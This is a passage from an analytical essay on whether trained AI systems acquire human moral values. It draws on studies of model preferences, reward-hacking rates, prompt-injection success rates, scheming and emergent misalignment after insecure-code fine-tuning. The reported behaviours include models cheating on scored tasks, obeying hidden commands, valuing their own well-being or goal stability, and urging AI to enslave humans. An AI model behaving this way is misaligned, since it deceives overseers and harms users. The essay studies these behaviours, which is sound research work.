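Carlsmith prefers a weaker version of the argument. He argues that because there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". It is a good reason to investigate what training favours, but it doesn't provide a specific probability of scheming.

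### An accidental history

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, offer a reason to believe premise 3. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book, they suggest that human kindness began as a side effect of our ancestors' need to predict one another. The easiest way for them to predict another brain was to use their own as a model. When people imagine what someone else feels, they partly feel it themselves, which is why they wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a guess and expect that the real history was more complicated.

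An AI can't take the same shortcut, because it has no toes and its network doesn't start out resembling a human brain. It has to learn about people as it learns about anything else unlike itself, and it could learn that stubbed toes hurt without feeling anything like a wince. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure how common kindness would be even among living things. They imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before living in large groups. These aliens might care about relatives in exact proportion to shared ancestry and never develop the goodwill humans can feel towards strangers.

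Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the movement to end slavery owed a lot to the Christian belief that God made everyone, and they are not confident that people would have reached the same moral view without it. They also reject the idea of raising an AI like a child, because the effects of an upbringing depend on the kind of brain the child has. This argument is a problem for Railton's hope that machines could "grow up socially".

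*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case is closer to an extended metaphor than to an argument, and that they offer no theory that data could refute. A more specific objection is that an AI could pick up some of the results of human history without repeating it, just as someone can copy out a poem without reliving the accidents in the poet's life that led to it. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, including what people have written about kindness.

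Yudkowsky and Soares compare human values to the blood in human arms, which robot arms don't need. But a robot arm trained on millions of recordings of human arms would move very much like a human arm, though it would still have no blood. Similarly, a language model may reproduce the words and actions of kind people without having whatever makes them kind. How much this matters depends on whether the model would still act like them in situations its training data doesn't cover, and we can't settle that by reasoning about evolution.

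### Values that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve as it learns, and values, which stay the same. Taylor thinks values are "oblique" to intelligence, meaning that they change as an agent becomes more intelligent but don't become the same in every agent.

One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent's choices may not reveal how much they depend on its beliefs and how much on its values. Suppose a machine thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely. Plan A makes 60 paperclips in rain and 20 in dry weather, for an average of 40, while plan B makes 30 and 40, for an average of 35, so the machine picks A. A second machine thinks that rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares only half as much about paperclips made in the rain. It scores plan A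 at ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 20, or about 26.7, and plan B at about 23.3. Its score for any plan is two-thirds of the first machine's, so the two machines always make the same choices. If odd beliefs can lead to the same choices as odd values, it seems strange to claim that intelligence affects only the beliefs.

Taylor puts more weight on the limits of real agents. An agent without much intelligence can't keep all its preferences consistent, and a more intelligent one has reasons to make them consistent, so an agent's values change as it becomes more intelligent. Some values also require understanding. An animal that can't do mathematics, for example, can't care about elegant proofs. An agent that adopts a new ontology may also have to decide what its old goals mean in the new terms.

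The main difficulty is that many apparent changes in values are changes in beliefs about how to serve those values. Someone who stops giving a friend peanuts after hearing about an allergy still wants the same thing for the friend. Taylor needs cases in which the final goal itself changes, and human cases are hard to interpret because nobody can fully list a person's final goals. The workshop planner, whose designer wrote its objective separately, shows that final goals can be separate from beliefs about how to achieve them.

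Still, Taylor's doubts apply better to trained systems than to that planner, because nobody writes a separate objective into a neural network. If those doubts are right, measuring the values of today's models tells us less about much more capable ones than we might hope, though nobody knows how much less. Taylor guesses that values and intelligence are about three degrees from complete convergence, and a reader suggested 60 degrees, but neither had a way to measure the angle.

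### Competition and the value of intelligence

Taylor leaves the direction of change open, but *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, predicts that among agents that compete with each other and improve themselves, the ones that last will increasingly value intelligence for its own sake. This is because intelligence helps in nearly every way of life, unlike a specialized trait such as claws. In the essay's example, evolution gave people a wish to explore the next valley and impress their neighbours, and with enough intelligence these wishes led to space rockets and particle physics. An agent that values intelligence above all may still have no interest in human welfare.

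A paperclip maximiser could pursue intelligence as a means of making more paperclips. The essay accepts this but argues that such an agent is unlikely to keep its original goal through many rounds of competition and self-modification. It concedes that its hardest case is an agent with a foolish goal that gets far enough ahead to shut down all competition. It replies that keeping permanent control would itself be an extremely difficult intellectual task. But this shows only that the agent would have to remain intelligent, which it could do in order to keep making paperclips.

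Selection doesn't always favour intelligence. One reader pointed out that ants are very successful without much of it, and suggested that huge numbers of simple programs might outcompete a few highly intelligent ones if they could copy themselves easily and adopt each other's techniques. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

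A more basic problem with the prediction is that current systems mostly don't survive by defeating one another. Companies decide which models to develop further, and customers decide which ones to pay for. This selection favours whatever impresses developers and customers, which could be honest work or just the appearance of it.

### Values learned from human writing

Heylighen thinks the way people select AI systems is a reason for optimism. Animals fight for food and status because they descend from animals that won such fights. A language model has no such ancestry and does nothing to keep itself running, and its developers select it for being useful. He therefore sees no reason for it to want power. He worries more that it will flatter its users, including those who are becoming delusional.

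Heylighen also expects language models to give ethical answers by default. A model writes by continuing the text so far in a plausible way, and it learned what is plausible from people who mostly respected ordinary morality. If the text begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". Heylighen applies this to the paperclip maximiser. He argues that a language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would look up machinery and materials, but would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

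This explains well why a language model doesn't resemble a planner that searches through every possible action. But human writing also contains a lot of lying, cheating and murder, some of it described in enough detail to learn from, and which continuation is plausible depends on the context. After training a model to imitate text, developers also use reinforcement learning, which can reward the model for getting a result, such as passing an automatic check, however it got there. If cheating passes the check, training can strengthen it even if most of the people who wrote the training data would have disapproved. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which a system finds loopholes in its objective, as a real problem.

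The four accounts make different predictions, although none of them is precise.

| Account | What to expect of trained systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Motives unlike human kindness, even in systems that describe kindness well | Systems that keep acting kindly in situations far from their training, when nothing rewards them for it |
| Taylor | Values that shift as systems understand more, without all becoming the same | Systems that become much more intelligent and keep exactly the same goals |
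| *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* | A growing concern for intelligence itself | Agents with rigid goals that regularly beat agents that seek intelligence |
| Heylighen | Roughly the values in human writing | Systems that learned from human writing but often break ordinary rules without prompting |

### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can test some of this by asking models to choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which it would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option came first.

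They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency, and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of ½. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

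Utilities of this kind fitted the larger models' answers better than the smaller models'. The larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The larger models' preferences over gambles also came closer to following expected utility.

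Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This makes it less likely that the utilities come only from the two-option format, though the models were still stating choices rather than acting on them.

No developer would have asked for some of the preferences. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. A model with such preferences may deny them if asked directly. The exact figures warrant some caution because they come from a fitted curve on which each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. If that amount is small, even a slight preference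 for one country produces a large exchange rate.

### Whether models' values converge

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences. They treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. As the models' scores on a broad multiple-choice exam rose, the similarity increased and the spread of utilities among models with similar scores fell. The pattern held across different families of models.

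This is strong evidence that the values of trained models are not random draws. With 500 outcomes, two lists of independent random utilities averaging zero would nearly always have a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1.

The similarity between the models' preferences is much weaker evidence that intelligence leads every mind to the same values. The researchers suggest that the models became alike because they learned from overlapping collections of text, but they didn't test this by training models on different texts. Companies also later train their chatbots to behave in similar ways, which could have the same effect. Students who all use one textbook will give increasingly similar answers as they study harder, even where the textbook is wrong. The models' preferences converged with one another, so a shared preference for some nationalities over others would count as convergence too.

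At least in small models, developers can change these stated preferences quite easily through further training. In another experiment, the researchers simulated an assembly of citizens using profiles from US census data, then trained a small model to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Larger models had a stronger dislike than smaller ones for outcomes in which their own strong preferences would later reverse. This fits the argument that agents protect their goals, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The researchers point out that the finding doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

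### When the options change slightly

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the models' preferences are as coherent as this suggests. A utility function may fit a fixed set of answers without predicting what the model will choose next. They therefore tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B, as it should.

They took statements from the earlier study and had a language model write weaker and stronger versions of each, making "ladders" of seven steps from worst to best. After checking the ladders for mistakes, they kept 100. They then compared every step with 30 other statements, asking 20 times for each pair. A model should choose a higher step over a given rival at least as often as it chooses a lower one. A single drop anywhere on the ladder counted as a failure.

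On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. The 16 set-ups, which included some models both with and without a reasoning step before the answer, ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. When shown two steps of the same ladder side by side, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures weren't due to misunderstanding the ladders.

Larger models didn't do consistently better. The small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% without reasoning, and 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% with it. But the score of another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

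The test is strict because a ladder passes only if all six steps go up. If drops happened independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps went the wrong way. Seven different numbers in random order would pass about once in 5,000 tries. Neighbouring outcomes on a ladder are also very similar, whereas the earlier study looked for circular preferences among outcomes as different as a kayak and a cut in poverty. Models could easily be consistent about large differences and erratic about small ones, as people often are.

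The test's scores can also be too high, because a model that never chooses the ladder's statement gets a perfect score. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best pass rate but also the smallest share of ladders with a statistically clear upward trend, at 58%. Its choices often stayed the same however good or bad the ladder's statement was. That can be reasonable, since someone might prefer saving a species to owning any kayak, but it means a high score isn't always a sign of finely ordered values.

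The two studies suggest that language models have real but rough preferences. Neither shows what a model's final goals are, because a model may prefer something only as a means to something else. Most people would choose to receive $500,000, for example, but hardly any of them want money for its own sake. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to rate situations by how likely they were to lead to good results, which is how instrumental preferences should work, but this doesn't show which results, if any, a model wants for their own sake. A model might also be answering as it expects a helpful assistant to answer, and neither study required it to give anything up.

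### What cheating reveals

Tests of behaviour avoid some of these problems. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of its safety tests in December 2026. One of them measures reward hacking by AI agents, meaning how often they exploit a weakness in the way a task is scored without doing the task itself. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results from 25 test scenarios:

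| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. All these models learned from huge amounts of human writing, so that alone doesn't determine how honest a model will be. This is a problem for Heylighen's claim that ethical behaviour is the default, at least once developers have added further training. The low rates are a problem for the view that such training must produce cheats. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that models often learn to cheat in training, when they get a reward for passing a check without doing the task.

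Even a low rate of cheating matters if the opportunities are frequent. An agent with 50 opportunities a day would cheat about twice at a rate of 4.1% and about 31 times at 62.8%. These figures assume that ordinary work resembles the 25 scenarios, which may not be true.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also looks for cheating in its evaluations. It counts an action as cheating if the action falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Nobody prompts the models to cheat. Another language model reads each model's reasoning and actions to find violations. It may miss some, so the institute treats the results as minimum estimates.

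A model's behaviour can also depend on who is giving it instructions. Gray Swan tests whether attackers can redirect a model by hiding commands in material that it reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It is hard to say that a model has a firm goal of its own if hidden commands can so easily give it another.

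Cheating doesn't reveal a final goal either, because several causes would produce the same behaviour. A model might want a high score for its own sake, or want to please whoever set the task. It might have misread the rules. It might also have no goal beyond the conversation, just a habit of taking shortcuts that training rewarded. A low rate of cheating is equally ambiguous, since the model could care about honesty or could have learned to recognise tests.

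Researchers could separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a model stops cheating when it believes nobody is scoring it, it was probably seeking the score or someone's approval. If it stops when the rules are made clearer, it had probably misunderstood them. If it keeps taking the same shortcut when the shortcut no longer earns anything, habit is the more likely explanation.

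## Whether an AI would have human moral concepts

A model that cheats on a task may know what cheating is. It may spot cheating by other models and predict how its users will react if they find out that it cheated. Whether it shares the human concept of cheating depends on what "sharing a concept" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

| What a system might do | What this would mean for cruelty |
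|---|---|
| Predict how people use the word | It guesses correctly which acts people will call cruel |
| Represent the category internally | Something inside it tracks cruelty, whatever words describe the act |
| Extend the category as people would | It judges a new kind of act as people would after thinking about it |
| Be guided by the category | It avoids acts because they are cruel |

A system can predict how people use a moral word without being guided by what the word stands for. Suppose a company trains a system to recommend videos that keep people watching, and outrage has that effect. The system learns to predict which videos viewers will call cruel and recommends more of them, so it promotes more cruelty as its predictions improve.

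A system can also predict what people will consider unfair without being guided by fairness itself. Suppose a system is negotiating how to split $100 and has learned that people reject offers below $30 as unfair, so it offers $30. A system guided by fairness might offer $50, even to someone who would have accepted less.

A system can sometimes predict which stories people would call cruel without having a concept of cruelty. A filter that looks for words like "kicked" and "whimpered" could classify most stories correctly, but it would miss one about a man who politely convinces a lonely neighbour that nobody has ever liked her. A system that represented cruelty internally would respond to that story in some of the same ways as to one with kicking and whimpering, even though the two share hardly any words.

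Extending a concept to new cases is difficult because people may not have decided what they think. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, gives the example of Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Some philosophers take it to require that people actually consent to how they are treated, others that they could consent, and others that they would rationally agree from an impartial standpoint. Surgery on an unconscious patient fails the first test and may pass the other two.

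A machine with one strict interpretation of moral concepts would sometimes seem inhuman, like the robot in the film *I, Robot* that rescues a man instead of a child because the man's chance of survival is slightly higher. A machine that could choose its own interpretation might pick one that excused something terrible. A machine that learned from human behaviour would copy human failings. Arvan thinks that people settle how to interpret moral concepts by imagining how different choices would turn out and then negotiating with one another, and that machines could learn to do this better than we do. If he is right about people, they have not fully worked out what a moral concept correctly applies to, so a machine can't look it up.

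An agent could also try to follow a moral concept but misapply it. A machine might want to prevent cruelty but think that only physical pain counts. It would stop anyone who kicked a lonely neighbour but do nothing about a man who hurt her only with words.

### Whether different minds find the same categories

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners in the same environment tend to settle on the same categories, because the categories reflect patterns in the environment itself. As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that a baby can learn the word "dog" from a handful of examples, although an adult who points at a dog could mean its tail, its colour or the whole scene. The baby must already have picked out dogs as the kind of thing that might have a name. Neural networks also seem to contain many categories that people recognise, and engineers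 have had some success in merging parts of different networks.

None of this guarantees that two minds will have matching concepts, because two models can make identical predictions and have completely different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this problem famous. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when one agent can be certain that its concept translates into another's.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable Λ, which may be different for Alice and for Bob. The variable has to explain the whole connection. Once an agent knows Λ, observing X₁ gives it no further information about X₂:

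P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable can always be worked out from Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. If a fact can be worked out from either one alone, it is part of what connects them, so Bob's variable has to include it. The condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and Alice's would then have to be worked out from that alone.

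Temperature is an example. Take a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and consider two distant parts of it, one on the left and one on the right. You can work out the temperature from either part, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other. So Bob's concepts must determine the temperature, however strange they are. But if Alice thinks in terms of "hot, with a certain molecule on the left moving upwards", Bob may have no equivalent, because you can't work out what that molecule is doing from the right-hand part.

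The result also holds approximately. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, either batch will nearly always show which side the coin favours. Any set of concepts that explains what the batches have in common will therefore nearly always determine the favoured side too. If every bias is equally likely, the two batches indicate different sides only about 2% of the time, and in those cases the coin is almost always close to fair. Moral categories might have similar borderline cases, with wide agreement about torture and much less about fishing.

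The theorem doesn't show that every useful concept translates, because many pairs of observations have no variable that meets both conditions. Even when the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, the translation could be as long and patternless as a table that pairs cities with arbitrary numbers.

### Data about people and data about everything else

Whether moral categories are natural in this sense depends on what the learner observes. If two large libraries contain human writing by different authors, a careful reader of either one could work out that people consider it cruel to torture a cat for fun. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that anything that fully explained what the libraries have in common would have to contain this information in some form. Real models explain their data only partly, but the argument is still a good reason to expect a system that learns from human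 writing to learn what people call cruel, at least in clear cases.

A mind could learn how gravity works by studying lifeless planets, but it would learn nothing about cruelty from them. If it had studied nothing else, it would have no reason to form the concept of cruelty, however intelligent it was.

The hypothesis therefore has a modest version, that learners will find our moral categories in data about people, and an ambitious version, that they will find them in the world at large. Aliens who had never met us would probably know about circles but not about the offside rule in football. After studying us for a year they would know both, though understanding the rule might not make them want to play. The modest version requires only that they could learn the concept of cruelty as they learned offside, by studying us, while the ambitious version implies that they could have it before meeting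 us, as with circles. Language models can't provide much evidence for the ambitious version, because they learned from data produced by people.

Yudkowsky seems to doubt even parts of the modest version. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this doubt accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's terms, the AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what they meant. Even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would apply its own idea of a human, and might replace us with something that fitted that idea but needed fewer resources. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at about 10–20%.

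According to a reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's, an AI may well have thoughts about electrons, but its concepts will probably differ more from ours when they depend partly on how the thinker's mind works. For example, people find some things easy to understand because other things take effort, but an AI that had nothing like effort might instead classify problems by which of seven methods worked on them. The reply describes human values as "heavily reflective concepts" of this kind.

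Other commenters answer that any system that predicts people has to keep track of what they want. Knowing what someone is aiming at helps predict what they will do, just as knowing the right answer helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. This seems compatible with Yudkowsky's point, because an AI might have an excellent model of what humans find easy without ever sorting its own problems into easy and hard.

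One of these commenters sees no particular reason why the AI's own values should match the human values it represents. Wentworth is not very optimistic about this step either. In an earlier post, *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave about a 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned if developers carried on as they were.

### Bodies, scarcity and cooperation

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, offers a reason to believe something like the ambitious version. He argues that an AI with intelligence as broad and adaptable as ours would need a body, or at least would need to perceive the world as if it had one. It would then live under the conditions that gave rise to human morality:

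- Resources are finite, so agents with conflicting goals have to deal with one another somehow.
- Agents need to cooperate with other intelligent agents in order to flourish.
- Much of the world consists of tools, buildings, knowledge and culture that agents share.

Cruz concludes that AIs' values will probably vary no more than humans' values do. He doesn't expect AIs to always be good, since humans aren't, and he accepts that an AI with alien values is possible in principle.

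The conditions Cruz describes make it likely that an AI would have concepts of promising, sharing and retaliation. They give less reason to expect it to care about everyone it deals with. Cruz lists deception and open conflict among the ways to deal with a rival for resources. Wolves also have bodies, limited food and a need to cooperate, but they look after their own pack and show no concern for deer.

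Part of Cruz's answer is that a mind too different from ours wouldn't seem intelligent to us. He ranks dogs second only to humans in open-ended intelligence, ahead of bonobos and dolphins, because dogs fit so well into human social life. But a machine that didn't count as intelligent by this definition would be just as good at planning. Language models also cast doubt on the claim that broad intelligence needs a body. They handle a wide range of problems without one, although they learned from people who had bodies.

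### Moral words on another planet

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons invented the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment in the early 1990s to test philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use it. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a version in which the amount of happiness an act produces regulates how people on Earth use the word "good". On Twin Earth, people call an act good if they could will everyone to act the same way. Both communities use the word to decide what to do and whom to resent.

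Suppose that killing one innocent person would save five. Someone from Earth says the killing would be good, and someone from Twin Earth says it wouldn't. According to Boyd's theory, they are talking about different properties, so both can be right, as if one meant river banks and the other meant banks that lend money. Horgan and Timmons think it is clear that "good" refers to the same thing on both planets and that the two speakers really disagree, which would mean that Boyd's theory is wrong.

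The example assumes that different properties could regulate two words with the same job, and that our reactions to imaginary speakers are good evidence of what their words mean. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that these reactions are unreliable, while Horgan and Timmons have defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (2024) makes a similar case against causal theories, but it considers one person's own concepts instead of relying on disagreements between people.

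A machine could use a word as we use "good", to decide what to do, but apply it to very different acts. The machine would be disagreeing with us about what is good if Horgan and Timmons are right, and talking about something else if Boyd is right. It would behave the same way in both cases, so safety doesn't depend on which view is right. A language model is also less foreign than someone from Twin Earth, because it learned the word from us.

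Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, describes a possible community with a concept, ought\*, that guides their decisions as "ought" guides ours but picks out different acts. We may know that we ought to do one thing while they also know that they ought\* to do the opposite. If we say that they ought to use our concept, they can reply that we ought\* to use theirs. McPherson, in *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of Eklund's 2017 book on the problem, imagines a Bad Guy whose bad acts accord perfectly with his own community's concepts. He can answer every criticism we make with a matching criticism of us, and neither side makes a mistake. The paperclip maximiser could do the same if its ought\* picked out whatever led to the most paperclips.

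This problem arises only if two concepts can have the same role in guiding action and still pick out different acts. Some philosophers might say that the role determines what a concept refers to, so any concept that guided the machine's decisions in the right way would refer to what it ought to do. Eklund finds it mysterious how a role could determine reference. He also thinks that a similar problem would arise with a community whose concepts had no close counterparts among ours. McPherson complains that the book never describes the role in much detail. The book also takes only a paragraph to reject a natural reply, that our concepts are special because they pick out genuinely normative properties.

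Eklund presents this as a problem mainly for people who think reality itself favours some acts over others. A more relaxed realist can accept that there are objective facts about both what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do, and Eklund suspects there may be nothing more to say. On that view, a machine could learn every moral truth we know and keep using a different concept to make its decisions.

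### Pebbles and prime numbers

Yudkowsky's story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is about a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles. The reader can work out that a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, but no pebble-sorter ever does. They can tell by intuition that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct, but they can't say why. A great leader once declared that 91 (7 × 13) was correct, and it took centuries for his people to agree that he was wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 (19 × 103). The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

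The pebble-sorters are about to build AI, and most of them aren't worried. They reason that cleverer creatures have always made better heaps, so no superintelligence would be stupid enough to make a heap of 8. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would easily see that the pebble-sorters were talking about prime numbers. It surely would, and it would be better than any pebble-sorter at predicting their judgements and extending them to enormous heaps, but it would have no more reason than we have to build prime heaps.

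The story assumes that the pebble-sorters' passion is an accident with no basis outside themselves. A moral realist will say that human morality is different, because suffering matters in a way that the size of a heap does not. The story can't settle that question, but it does undermine one argument for expecting an AI to share human morals, which is that people have come to agree about more moral questions as they have become richer and better educated. The pebble-sorters have a similar history of growing agreement, and it gives them no reason to expect other minds to care about heaps.

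Human values may have no hidden rule as simple as "prime". In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people have many separate values that don't derive from one another. A mother doesn't love her daughter as a means to some further goal, for example. Yet people often propose a single goal for a superintelligence, such as maximising complexity. Defenders of this goal say the machine would encourage a mother's love because the relationship is complex. Yudkowsky replies that a machine maximising complexity would look for something even more complex. He adds that anyone who defends complexity because it leads to love must value love itself.

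Leaving out a single value could be disastrous. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that wants everything for us that we want for ourselves, except control over our own lives.

His argument is about the values people actually have, which may not be the ones they should have. One commenter recommends trying to reduce your own morality to as few principles as possible. When the principles conflict with the original morality, the commenter often finds that the morality needs correcting rather than the principles, and many utilitarians would agree.

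Complexity is also a bigger obstacle to writing human values down than to learning them. Yudkowsky compares writing them down to compressing a large computer file to 10 bits. Nobody can do that, but any computer can copy the file. Similarly, language models learn English spelling without difficulty, even though it is full of exceptions. But if human values are complex, a machine is very unlikely to arrive at them without data about humans, which counts against the ambitious version of natural abstraction.

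### Values and surface features

Experiments can test how language models extend human values to new cases. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difficulty. Suppose you always choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and by coincidence they have all been family doctors. An AI assistant could conclude either that you want a say in your treatment or that you like family doctors.

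The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language over an informal one that promotes justice. The model must then predict whether this user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The researchers took the values from standard lists in ethics and psychology and used surface features that participants had rated as shallow.

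The nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and each scored below the 50% that guessing would give. Showing them more examples made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because they often mentioned the surface feature in their reasoning. Tradition was the only value the models followed about half the time.

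When the researchers told the models which values were involved, the models could match those values to the right options with high accuracy, so these scores don't show that they lacked the concepts. The models could apparently recognise justice in a description, but they didn't often use it to explain someone's choices.

The surface answer isn't clearly wrong either, because both explanations fit the user's past choices perfectly, and someone who has chosen formal language 40 times may simply like it. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a model shouldn't always go by the value. In one of their checks, people predicted 91% of the time that the user would follow the value. But the researchers had told them what the user valued and had not separated the value from its usual surface feature, so the check doesn't show how people would do on the main test. The models date from 2024 and early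 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark measures whether a model can work out what someone else cares about and apply that to a new choice. A model could get the same score whether or not it valued justice itself.

### Training on insecure code

Studies of fine-tuning, in which developers give a finished model further training on a small set of examples, suggest that models can generalise much more deeply. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples didn't discuss ethics. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. It did this in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions.

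The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This did not have the same effect, even though the assistant wrote the same kind of code. The difference seems to be that the assistant betrayed the user in the first version and did what the user wanted in the second.

Other researchers looked for the change inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues used a direction found in one misaligned model's internal activity to suppress bad behaviour in others, including some trained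 on different data.

Training these models on insecure code also led them to give malicious advice and express contempt for humans, though nobody had told them that these behaviors belong together. This is good evidence that the models represent something like malice internally and extend it from code to conversation roughly as people would. The category may be cruder than a human moral concept, perhaps closer to "how villains talk", which a model could learn from fiction.

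The results are much less encouraging about motivation. The models had apparently learned this category before the fine-tuning, when they were behaving well. Training on insecure code could change how they used their existing idea of right and wrong without teaching them a new one. Both a helpful assistant and a hostile one can use the same concept, so having it doesn't determine which of them a model will be.

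An AI may not need human-like motives to behave safely. The online essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers the possibility that today's models behave well because of a complicated mix of "strange alien drives". If so, it suggests, more powerful systems might behave at least as well for similar reasons. The fine-tuning studies show that further training can easily disrupt such good behaviour, though the OpenAI team also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore it in a misaligned model.
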